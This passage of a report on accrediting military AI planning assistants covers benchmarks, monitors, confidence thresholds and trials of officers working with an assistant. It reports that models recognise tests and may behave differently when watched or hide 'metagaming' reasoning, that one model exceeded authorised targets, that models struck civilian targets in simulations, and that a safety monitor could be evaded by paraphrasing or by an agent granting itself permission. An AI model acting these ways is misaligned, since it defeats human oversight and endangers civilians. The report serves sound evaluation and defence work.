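WARBENCH tests that ability. Li and colleagues gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and asked for a course of action. They discarded scenarios that a model seemed to remember. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war in 92.0% of the cases where a legal constraint applied. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied in 31.0%. Models that mentioned the relevant constraint more often also complied more often, which suggests that most violations came from failing to recognize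 it. Rounding Llama's weights to 4 bits reduced its compliance to 7.5%, which is a good reason for the headquarters to record the number format in the assistant's configuration.

Three of the language models under test also scored the answers, using checklists written by experts in military law. Li and colleagues checked this method on 27 scenarios. Five candidate judges agreed with human experts in 88.9% of cases on average when they used the checklists, and in 71.1% when they did not. That is accurate enough to separate a model that scores 92% from one that scores 31%, but not to enforce a 5% limit, because a judge that is wrong in one case out of nine makes mistakes more often than the limit allows the assistant to. People should therefore decide what counts as a critical error in the evacuation test, though a language model could point them to suspicious passages.

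The two benchmarks also differ on refusals, which Johns and colleagues count as failures and Li and colleagues report separately. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the WARBENCH scenarios. All three closed commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union. A refusal contains no false facts, so it would count as a clean draft under the evacuation criterion. The headquarters should count it as a failure of usefulness. Otherwise, an assistant could pass the error test by refusing everything.

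*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) studied models' choices over a whole simulated crisis. In each of 90 simulations, one model played six countries for 14 turns and chose each country's actions from a list of 30. Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7% of its 30 runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from an average of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have encouraged aggression. The study also had no human players for comparison, so the figures don't show whether officers would have done better.

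All 90 runs used the same crisis, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. They are good evidence that LLaMA-3.1 behaved worse than Gemini-2.5 in that crisis, but for judging behavior in other crises, the effective sample size is closer to three than to 90.

The rise over time affects what should count as one trial. The evacuation assistant starts fresh in each planning cycle, so one draft is a fair unit to test. If its developers let it remember earlier cycles, the testers would have to run whole three-day sequences and count each as a single trial.

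### Ranking models by weighted scores

In *Trust but Verify* (Air University Press), Perry (2026), an Air Force officer, tries to combine many benchmark scores into one military ranking of language models. He proposes judging the models by their character, competence and control, much as a commander judges a lieutenant. He weights each measure, from 0.8 for privacy to 1.5 for factual knowledge and for resisting false statements in a prompt.

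Perry wanted to multiply each score by its weight, but the measures used different scales, so he compared the models' ranks instead. He paid most attention to the measures with the highest weights. Models from OpenAI and Meta did best. The data came from a 2024 study of models that are now very old, such as GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The data included nothing on control.

Ranks are a poor basis for accreditation because some model always comes first, even if all of them are unacceptable. They also hide the size of the gaps between models, which may be one point or forty. Adding up weighted scores would let a strength in one area offset a dangerous fault in another. With Perry's weights, emotional awareness and low toxicity, at 1.0 each, would together count for more than avoiding hallucinations, at 1.4. Perry warns that excellence in one area is not enough, and he offers his table as a guide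 to further experiments, not a final verdict. His weights could still help a headquarters decide which faults need their own pass mark.

### What a benchmark score can support

A benchmark score is better evidence for rejecting a model than for accepting one. If a model authorises strikes on hospitals, as the small models in WARBENCH frequently did, a headquarters can rule it out for planning without writing 126 scenarios. Scores can also help the headquarters choose two or three candidates for a full test, decide which factors to vary, and notice early if a new version has become worse at something.

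No score on these benchmarks can show that at most 5% of the assistant's drafts contain a critical error. Their questions don't come from the intended use, and the researchers tested models without the assistant's instructions, bridge register or filters. A 95% score on legal questions also doesn't mean a 5% error rate in plans, because a plan depends on many facts and one wrong bridge is enough to ruin it.

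Developers' own figures need similar care. Fortune (2026) quotes the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who complained that OpenAI had not even given the number of test items behind a hallucination score for GPT-6 Astra. Without that number, nobody can calculate a confidence limit for the score. The article also describes "benchmaxxing", in which companies rerun evaluations under different conditions to get the highest score, much like the retakes that the headquarters should forbid.

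How much a perfect result shows depends on the number of trials. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases on a new test, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is clearly a large improvement, but no failures in 59 independent trials would still be compatible with a true failure rate of 5%, and no failures in 299 with a rate of 1%.

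### Models that recognise a test

The calculations so far assume that the assistant is as likely to make an error in the field as in the test. That may not be true if it can tell the two apart, and current models sometimes can. Fortune (2025) reported that about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included remarks by the model that it suspected it was being tested, especially when the scenario was strange. In mid-2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 made such remarks significantly more often than the company's earlier models.

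The trade-news site Forkast reports that in tests by Apollo Research, a safety lab, GPT-5.6 Sol's output showed awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Apollo cautioned that the newer model might be less aware of the tests or might only show its awareness less, so the lower figure isn't necessarily reassuring. OpenAI warns that reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario, which it calls "metagaming," may not stay visible in what a model writes.

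The outside evaluator METR (2026) examined GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote that ordinary testing before release cannot establish whether models are simply learning to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. A military headquarters would usually have less access than METR.

More trials won't correct for an assistant that behaves differently when it suspects a test. If it made critical errors in 1% of drafts when it suspected a test and in 8% when it didn't, ten thousand scenarios it recognised as tests would only give a very precise estimate of the 1%. OpenAI likewise warned in a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh that result alongside the findings on the model's awareness of being tested.

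The danger for the evacuation assistant is probably modest. Most of this evidence comes from tests that give a model an incentive to deceive someone or break a rule, and there is less reason to expect a model to plan bus routes differently during a test. But it might check its citations more carefully, and the results would then overstate its accuracy in normal use. The danger is greater for a model that advises on the use of force, because it may recommend restraint when it detects signs that its restraint is being graded.

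Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as part of a test, as Claude models did in the cybersecurity incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic later raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents. The headquarters should therefore make each test as much like real use as it can, with the same form, the same servers and reports as untidy as real ones.

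One obvious clue is the word "EXERCISE", which military exercise messages usually carry so that nobody mistakes them for real ones. The testers could easily study its effect by running all 126 scenarios twice on an isolated network, once with the word and once without, and comparing the errors. They would not count the labelled runs towards the pass mark, because real reports won't carry the label. If the error rate rose from 2% with the label to 15% without it, they would expect about 3 errors in one set and 19 in the other, a difference they could hardly miss. A rise from 2% to 4% would mean about 3 errors against 5, which could easily be chance. The experiment also covers only this one clue, and the model may respond to others that the testers haven't thought of.

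## Finding where the model stops being reliable

Suppose the evacuation assistant passes its test, with two critical errors in 126 scenarios. On the third day of a real evacuation, a tank at the port starts leaking chlorine, which no test scenario included. The reports are recent, in English and few enough for the form to accept, so the assistant produces three fluent drafts as usual. Whether the officers should rely on these drafts depends on the assistant's competence domain, the range of tasks and conditions in which it is reliable enough for the use. The test sampled part of that domain but did not establish its limits.

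### Extrapolating by physical law

Department of Defense Manual 5000.102 forbids accrediting a simulation until verification and validation are complete for the intended region of the operational envelope. A lack of live data from that region may prevent accreditation, but testers may sometimes extrapolate from a region that has live data, using physical law or "other well-established sources of knowledge". If they do, they must understand the simulation's limitations and quantify the uncertainty.

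A missile shows why a physical law can justify this. The drag on it is:

drag = ½ ρ v² C A

Here ρ is the density of the air, v the missile's speed, C its drag coefficient and A its cross-sectional area. Suppose testers have fired the missile at altitudes up to 10 kilometres and want to use the simulation at 15. The air at 15 kilometres is about 47% as dense as at 10. The speed of sound is almost the same at both altitudes, so at a given speed the drag coefficient hardly changes. The drag at 15 kilometres should therefore be a little under half what it is at 10, and an engineer can put a margin of error on that figure. She also knows where the argument fails, such as at 100 kilometres, where the air is too thin to flow around the missile like a fluid and a coefficient measured lower down no longer applies.

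Nothing comparable exists for a language model. Scaling laws predict quite accurately how a model's average loss on text falls as developers train it with more computing power. But a tester can't work out from average loss whether the assistant will keep buses away from chlorine. She can extrapolate only for the parts of the assistant that are ordinary software, such as the route calculator, which adds up 50 stretches of road as reliably as 20.

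The closest substitute for a physical law is the observed pattern that models succeed less often as tasks demand more of them. This pattern is much weaker than a law, but researchers have used it to predict where models will fail.

### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) gives rubrics for 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that does not need the ability, to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of five people.

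They then ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted how each model's success rate fell as the demand rose. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model, for example, had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in three kinds of reasoning. It got 90.5% right on a school mathematics benchmark that typically demands levels 0 to 2, and 13.3% on olympiad problems that demand about level 4 and sometimes 5.

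A success rate of one half is far too low for accreditation. If success follows a logistic curve, a model with ability a answers a question of demand d correctly with this probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(k(d − a)))

Setting p to 95% gives d = a − 2.94/k, where k is the steepness of the curve. If we assume k is 1.5, a model with an ability of 4 would be 95% reliable only up to about level 2. A commander who sees a 4 on the profile could easily overestimate what the model can do.

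The volume scale measures how much material a question combines, and it may matter more for the assistant than any kind of reasoning. Suppose the assistant has an independent 99.9% chance of getting each fact in a draft right. About 2.5% of drafts with 25 facts will contain at least one error. With 52 facts, the rate rises to just over 5%, even though the individual facts are no harder.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple statistical predictor to estimate from the demand ratings whether a language model would answer a given question correctly. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The average score was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

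An earlier version of the work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), gives the results for each language model. On new benchmarks, the method's score for predicting success fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, a reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in the data, because the 63 tasks do not cover every combination of demands and few of the questions are hard enough for the best models. Since o1 is now about two years old, even fewer would be hard for current models. Two rival methods that predicted success from the wording of the question did worse on new benchmarks, scoring 0.69 and 0.48.

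The headquarters most needs predictions for unfamiliar requests, so the relevant AUROC is 0.75. If the scores for good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width, a filter with that AUROC, set to catch 90% of the bad answers, also stops about 63% of the good ones. With an AUROC of 0.84, it would still stop about 45% of the good answers.

In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled the abilities of six models from Google and OpenAI and asked 410 employees which abilities their work draws on. Planning was among the most important abilities for nearly every activity and among the weakest in the models, although Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of the others. Because the employees rated how much each ability matters but not what level of it a task requires, the resulting scores can rank models for a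 task but can't show that any of them is good enough. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide what to pilot. They also argue that a less capable system with predictable failures is easier to deploy than a more accurate one whose failures follow no pattern, because staff can plan around failures they expect.

Performance is harder to predict for agents. In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026), ability scores were most useful for predicting how well a model plans and chooses its actions, and least useful for predicting how well it recovers from a mistake or recognises when to stop. This limitation matters a great deal for a system such as Thunderforge, but little for the evacuation assistant, which writes its drafts in one run.

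Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict the success of coding agents with a formula that separates the language model from its scaffold, the tools and instructions around it:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_scaffold − β_task)

The two θ terms are abilities, β is the difficulty of the task, and σ is the logistic function. The formula can predict how a new pairing of model and scaffold will perform only if the data already include each of them separately. The evacuation assistant's scaffold exists nowhere else, so the headquarters would have to run its own tests before using the formula.

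Even so, the rubrics give testers a rough scale for rating requests, which they would otherwise lack. The headquarters could rate its 126 scenarios and every new request, and warn the officers when a request demands more than any scenario did. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics do not fully cover navigation, which an evacuation plan needs. Also, an assistant that passes its test has made at most two errors, too few to show where it starts to fail. The testers would have to deliberately test it beyond its intended use, for example with 60, 80 and 100 reports, until it fails often enough to show a pattern.

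### Letting the assistant abstain

A model may answer even when it lacks the ability to answer correctly. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tests whether predictions of a model's performance improve when they include tendencies such as answering beyond its knowledge. A more direct remedy is to let the assistant abstain. Software gives each draft a confidence score and shows officers only the drafts that score above a threshold. Officers write their own when a draft is withheld.

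The simplest way to get a score is to ask the model how sure it is. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), language models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. All overestimated how often they would succeed, but most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct. If drafts with a confidence score of 95% are right 80% of the time, the software can display 80% instead. Adjusting the scores this way doesn't help if they are no better than chance at ranking good drafts above bad ones.

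A second language model can also supply the score. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues compared this with their targeted tests of what-if answers, using the programs that had produced most of the errors. They tried three judges built on Claude Haiku, a small model. At any threshold that released more than 5% of the answers, at least 1.8% of the released answers were wrong. The targeted tests released 81% of the answers, none of them wrong. A judge built on the stronger Claude Sonnet also made no errors, but they tested it on only 101 answers.

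Conformal methods choose the threshold in a way that carries a guarantee. The developers set aside n calibration scenarios, run the assistant on them, and count the bad drafts that score above each possible threshold. Suppose they want the expected share of requests that receive a bad draft to be at most α. They then pick the lowest threshold at which k, the number of bad drafts above it, satisfies:

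(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 126 calibration scenarios and a limit of 5%, at most 5 critical errors can get past the threshold. If an early version of the assistant made 12 critical errors in those scenarios, the developers would raise the threshold until it blocked at least 7 of them. This requires no knowledge of how the model works, so it suits a headquarters that has bought its model from a supplier.

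This guarantee is weaker than the headquarters' criterion. It holds on average over the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, so it does not provide the 95% confidence that the criterion requires. It also limits bad drafts only as a share of all requests, including those on which the assistant abstains. If the assistant abstains half the time, as many as 10% of the drafts it releases could be bad.

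The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration scenarios and the new request could equally well have come in any order. In practice, future cases must resemble past ones. A chlorine leak or a militia that starts planting false reports breaks this assumption. The assistant that made two errors in 126 scenarios is already below the permitted five, so the rule would let it answer every request, even in unfamiliar conditions where the guarantee does not hold.

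The developers could instead use a conformal method to recognise unfamiliar requests. They would score each request for how unusual it looks and calculate:

p = (1 + number of calibration scenarios at least as unusual) / (n + 1)

If the software stops every request with p at or below 10%, it will wrongly stop at most 10% of requests that resemble the calibration scenarios. With 126 scenarios, it stops a request when no more than 11 of them look at least as unusual. The method doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar requests it will catch, because that depends on whether the score is sensitive to what is new. A score based on vocabulary would probably change if a request contained the word "chlorine", but it might not change at all if the militia took over an aid agency's account and sent reports in the usual style.

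Abstaining can also leave the staff with no answers. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues took programs written for one set of rules and tested them after a small rule change, such as adding one worker to a team. The programs got 47% of their answers wrong. The checking software withheld every answer, which was safe but useless. Releasing only the answers that matched those of a language model that had read the new rules gave answers to 47% of the questions, all of them correct. A headquarters whose assistant stopped answering as the fighting changed would need enough officers to draft every plan by hand.

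### Checking drafts against written rules

A written rule applies to unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones. For example, if no vehicle may cross a bridge rated below its weight, ordinary software can compare the vehicle's weight with the bridge's rating in every draft, whatever else has happened in the city.

Kekatos and colleagues built checks of this kind for a simulated AI agent that arranges the evacuation of casualties. The checks enforce rules on what an aircraft may carry under the protective medical emblem, who may receive casualty records, and how long an urgent casualty may wait. A single action rarely breaks these rules. In one case, the agent requests the emblem for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo list, and sends the aircraft across. Each step looks permissible on its own, but together they misuse the emblem.

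Three monitors follow the whole sequence of actions. One tracks where aircraft fly and where records go, another checks timing and prior permissions, and the third reads text such as cargo descriptions. Before an action takes effect, the software runs it in a copy of the simulation and blocks it if the result breaks a rule.

The first test used nine attacks and nine legitimate sequences. Each monitor alone let seven attacks through, and the best pair let three through. All three together, on the stricter of two settings, stopped every attack without blocking any legitimate sequence. A simpler check that looked at one action at a time let six attacks through and blocked three legitimate sequences.

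In a larger experiment, a planning program that did not know the rules ran 400 missions. Without the monitors, it broke a rule in 77% of them and delivered the casualty's record in all of them. With the monitors, it broke no rules and delivered the record in 85%. The monitors blocked something in 308 missions, and in about four-fifths of these the planner found a permitted alternative. In the other 60, it gave up because it could reach no permitted facility, so it could have delivered the record only by breaking a rule. With no violations in 400 missions, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%.

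The planner in that experiment was ordinary code. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a small language model by giving it a hostile instruction. The model reached a forbidden result in 6 of 12 missions without the monitors and in none of 12 with them. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

The team that built the monitors then looked for ways around them and found several. Three tools could store a record without passing the location check, and the agent could grant itself permission to release a record. The team fixed these faults and concluded that checks work only if they cover every action that could produce the forbidden result. The text monitor still relies on a list of keywords, so an attacker could evade it by paraphrasing.

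Similar checks would suit the evacuation assistant. Its developers could make it fill in a table of routes, vehicles and times with each draft, and software could check the table against the 72-hour limit and the bridge register. This would catch most drafts that break a numerical constraint, but it would miss a draft that sends buses downwind of the chlorine, because no rule covers chlorine.

### A filter for out-of-scope requests

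Suppose, for example, that the assistant gives wrong answers to 3% of requests within its tested scope and to 30% of those outside it. Suppose also that 10% of requests are out of scope, because events have changed or because officers have gradually started asking for more. The overall error rate is then 5.7% (0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 30%), which is over the 5% limit.

The developers add a filter that catches 90% of the out-of-scope requests and sends them to people. It also wrongly stops 10% of the in-scope requests. Out of 1,000 requests, it stops 90 of each kind, so people handle 18% of the total. Of the 820 requests that reach the assistant, 810 are in scope and 10 are not. About 27 of the assistant's answers (3.3%) are wrong.

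Now the fighting changes, and out-of-scope requests rise to 40%. The filter catches only half of them because the developers tuned it on requests from the first week. The assistant answers 740 of the next 1,000 requests, including 200 that are out of scope. About 76 of its answers are wrong, an error rate of 10.3%.

| Out-of-scope requests | Share of them the filter catches | Requests sent to people | Wrong answers among those given |
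|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No filter | 0% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 18% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 50% | 14% | 4.6% |
| 40% | 90% | 42% | 4.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 26% | 10.3% |
| 40% | No filter | 0% | 13.8% |

Either change alone would leave the error rate just under 5%, but they are likely to happen together, because the requests that suddenly become common are often ones the developers had no chance to tune the filter on. The officers may not notice either change. A filter that still worked would send them 42% of the requests, but this one sends 26%, so they would have less extra work just as the assistant's answers became less reliable.

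Even the 90% in the first week is optimistic. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a filter that catches 90% of one group while stopping 10% of the other has an AUROC of about 0.97, well above the 0.75 that Zhou and colleagues achieved on new benchmarks. But sorting requests by scope may be easier than predicting wrong answers, because a request about another city, for example, usually contains that city's name.

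### Which methods set a boundary

Of the three methods, only ability profiles estimate the competence domain in advance. They predict a gradual decline in success with no sharp edge, and they are least accurate for unfamiliar tasks. Their estimates can help the headquarters choose a model and decide where to test, but unlike the drag formula, they are not strong enough to justify extrapolation.

Confidence scores and filters detect some departures from the domain as they happen. They do not show where the domain ends, because their catch rate is known only for the kinds of departure that somebody has already tried.

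Checks against written rules firmly limit what approved drafts can contain, but they don't limit the domain. If every draft goes through the weight check and the register is correct, no approved route will include an overweight coach, even during a chlorine leak, but the rest of the draft may still be bad.

The firmest way to bound the domain is to restrict inputs with ordinary software and test the model within those limits. The evacuation assistant already refuses more than 40 reports or reports over a day old. The developers could add checks on the language and the city. Some conditions are harder for software to recognise, such as a chemical leak, jammed radios or a hijacked account. The chief planner could keep a list of these and go through it before each run. If any applied, the officers would draft by hand. Going through the list would take her about a minute, but it would catch only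 dangers that somebody had thought to list and that she knew had occurred.

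## Testing the staff and the model together

The commander in the example sees the plan his officers made from the evacuation assistant's drafts, not the drafts themselves. An assistant that makes critical errors in 4% of its drafts could be safe to use if the officers catch nearly every mistake, but it could be dangerous if they copy the drafts onto slides without reading them. The tests so far measured only the assistant, so the headquarters still has to test the officers working with it.

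### What the officers must be able to do

Under Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense manual on testing AI, testers evaluate how well people work with a system. They judge whether users can predict and interpret what it does, including when it leaves its expected operating conditions, and whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to protect the mission. They also assess accuracy, response time, workload and the quality of the instructions. The manual sets no pass marks for any of these, and it does not bind the headquarters.

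Staff who can predict the assistant's mistakes save effort. For example, an officer who expects errors when two reports spell a district's name differently can spend her ten minutes checking place names. Staff will find it harder to notice when the assistant is being used outside the conditions it was tested in, because its drafts stay fluent.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an aid that is better than one's own judgment. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for both in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to say whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person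 had ten rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right or wrong, so about half of it was wrong.

People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, those least familiar with AI switched 19% of the time, those moderately familiar 29%, and those most familiar 22%. An index that also counted knowledge and experience showed a similar pattern, with rates of 20%, 25% and 16%. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little familiarity with AI makes people overconfident in it. Many users of GenAI.mil may be in that position, since only about one in forty had received training by May.

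The switching rate counts every change of answer, whether to a right one or a wrong one, so it measures influence rather than mistakes. The subjects were also members of the public who had seconds to look at a picture and no documents to check, whereas a planning officer has more time and more to read.

People switched slightly more often, by just under two percentage points, when Horowitz and Kahn described the algorithm as extensively tested and trained rather than still in testing. The description had a larger effect on people who already trusted AI. An accredited assistant will come with such a description, so the approval itself may make officers check a little less. The headquarters should therefore tell the officers in its trial that the assistant has passed its tests, as it would in real use.

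The same people can trust a model both too little and too much. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own judgment, but also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An officer might skim a confident draft and still overrule it on a point where it was right. A trial therefore has to count the good drafts that officers reject as well as the bad ones they accept.

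Studies with military analysts are small. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) gave four image analysts of the Brazilian Air Force ten multiple-choice questions about a technical manual. A language model that could search the manual matched their score of 8 out of 10 and took 7.1 minutes, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. The analysts have not yet used the model, so the pilot didn't test whether they would notice its two wrong answers.

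### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared planning with and without AI in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The subjects are serving operators, so the series is more relevant to a headquarters than a survey of the public.

During DASH 2 in July 2025, seven developer teams built software to choose a weapon for a given target. Crews using the software then competed with crews working without it. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people and that two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90%.

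Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave a more cautious account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three. But he said some of the software's options would not have worked, such as using an infrared-guided weapon against a target under cloud.

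A person can spot that mistake in one option, but not in 6,000. Reading them all at one a minute would take 100 hours, and if 70% were valid, 1,800 would be invalid. In practice a crew would look only at the few options the software ranked highest, so the crew's safety would depend on the ranking.

DASH 3 followed in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British operators, who had to plan whole sequences of actions. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that the tools could produce plans in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

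In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so its software could read it. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

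People under stress wrote viable plans only 48% of the time, so they may also not be good at finding the 3% of the tool's plans that are not viable. Spotting a bad plan may be easier than writing a good one, but DASH 3 did not measure that. One lieutenant told Henley that some of the tool's answers were "about 80% solutions", and that this increased her trust in it. Without planted errors, nobody could tell whether she trusted it the right amount.

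A larger experiment in May 2026 combined tools from the earlier sprints. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain who said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. The team had also had a week of practice, so the software may not account for all of the improvement. The most recent DASH, which Henley describes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, compared baseline runs with runs using the vendors' software. That is the right comparison, but Henley gives no error rates.

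None of these accounts mentions planted errors or gives the number of bad options the operators approved after using the tools, which is the figure an accrediting official would most want.

### A trial for the evacuation cell

The headquarters could borrow 60 planning officers from other staffs, train them on the assistant and divide them into 20 teams of three. Over four days, each team would plan eight invented evacuations, four with the assistant and four by hand, in an order that varies from team to team. Half the sessions with the assistant and half the sessions by hand would last two hours, and the rest would last 45 minutes. For every scenario, some teams would use the assistant and others would plan by hand.

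In the sessions with the assistant, the teams receive 240 drafts (20 teams × 4 sessions × 3 drafts). The testers generate these beforehand, check that they are sound, and plant one critical error in each of 40 drafts, 20 for each time limit. They then show the drafts through the usual form, as if the assistant had just written them. The errors should come from the assistant's failures during development, because errors that testers invent may be easier to spot than those a model makes.

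Reviewers who don't know which teams had the assistant then read all 160 final plans. They record every critical error and whether it came from a draft or from the officers. The testers also record the time from the first report to the finished plan, including checking time, which figures such as DASH 2's eight seconds leave out. To measure workload, the officers can fill in the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire that covers mental demand and effort, among other things. Dantas and colleagues used it to measure how demanding their analysts found a report written by hand. The testers should be able to tell from the scores if the assistant only replaces tiring drafting with tiring checking.

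The trial can also cover the abilities in Manual 5000.101:

| Ability | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Predicting the assistant's behaviour | Officers read the reports and mark where they expect a mistake, before they see the drafts |
| Noticing that it has left its tested conditions | In one extra session, a report of a chlorine leak arrives halfway through, and the testers record whether the team stops using the drafts |
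| Reacting in time | The testers record how long a team takes to correct a bad draft, and whether the first buses would already have left |

Suppose the officers catch 14 of the 20 planted errors when they have two hours and 6 of 20 when they have 45 minutes. Their catch rates are then 70% and 30%. Suppose also that in real use 4% of drafts contain a critical error. The share of drafts whose error survives into the plan is:

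surviving errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With the same assistant, a critical error survives in 1.2% of drafts when the staff have two hours (0.04 × 0.3) and in 2.8% when they have 45 minutes (0.04 × 0.7). Over the 18 drafts of a three-day evacuation, that is roughly one surviving error in every five evacuations with two hours per draft, and one in every two with 45 minutes.

If time made no difference, a gap this large would appear by luck in only about one trial in 40. The rates are much less certain. Catching 14 of 20 errors is consistent with a true catch rate from 46% to 88%, so an error might get through in 0.5% to 2.2% of drafts. The real range is wider, because a careless team will miss several errors for the same reason.

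Other combinations show how much depends on the officers:

| Drafts with a critical error | Share of errors the officers catch | Drafts whose error survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 70% | 1.2% |
| 4% | 30% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 70% | 0.6% |
| 2% | 40% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 70% | 6.0% |

The headquarters should repeat at least part of the trial when the model improves, because officers who see fewer mistakes may relax and catch a smaller share of them. If a new version of the assistant halves the error rate to 2%, but the officers then catch only 40% of the errors instead of 70%, just as many get through as before.

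The trial probably overstates how well the officers catch errors. The testers planted an error in one draft out of six, which keeps people alert. In a real evacuation with six drafts a day and a critical error rate of 4%, almost four days in five would have no critical errors (0.96^6 ≈ 0.78). By the third day, the officers may barely be checking the drafts. To test for this, the testers could give some teams mostly clean drafts with one planted error late on the last day, but they would need many such teams to get a reliable figure.

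### Whether a human check makes accreditation unnecessary

A common and reasonable objection to this testing is that the model doesn't need accreditation because a human makes the decision. Armies have never accredited the captain who drafts a plan. A major corrects it, a colonel corrects the major, and the commander answers for the result. People also notice problems that no test covered. An operator who knows that infrared sensors struggle with cloud can reject the weapon in General Claude's example even if the developers never considered weather. An experienced checker can also work with any model, whereas test results for one version may not hold for a version released a month later.

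The comparison with the captain leaves out that the colonel has worked with him for months and knows which of his figures to check. The headquarters can learn this about an assistant only by testing it. The last row of the table shows what happens without testing. If 20% of drafts are bad and officers catch 70% of the errors, 6% of drafts still pass on an error. A human check removes a share of the errors, so the number left depends on how many there were at the start.

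The argument also assumes that the check works, but it often hasn't. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defence. It concludes that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and that training, design and better procedures can reduce it. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's tracking and identification systems contributed to three deaths. The crews were part of the system, but established practice favoured its automated settings.

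A person's name on a document can hide an AI model's part in it. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated "Intel" Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays a report that a person wrote an intelligence analysis using false claims from an AI model. If the report is right, the next reader would have seen a human analyst's work and had less reason to suspect that a claim was invented.

Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is over-reliance by its users, not the technology itself. This supports testing the officers, but the model's error rate still matters because even careful officers catch only some of the errors. In an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best policy was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain ones, which fits badly with the rule that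 a human must check everything. That policy would be rash for an evacuation, where confidence scores may fail in new conditions and a mistake can kill, but the result suggests that officers should not spread their attention evenly.

The human check can replace formal accreditation where checking is quick and mistakes are easy to see. For example, an officer who asks for a summary of a one-page report can check it against the report. For the evacuation assistant, the accreditation authority should approve the officers and the assistant together, under a stated time limit. The 5% limit on the assistant's own errors should still apply, in case the officers skip their checks.

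### The strike on a school in Minab

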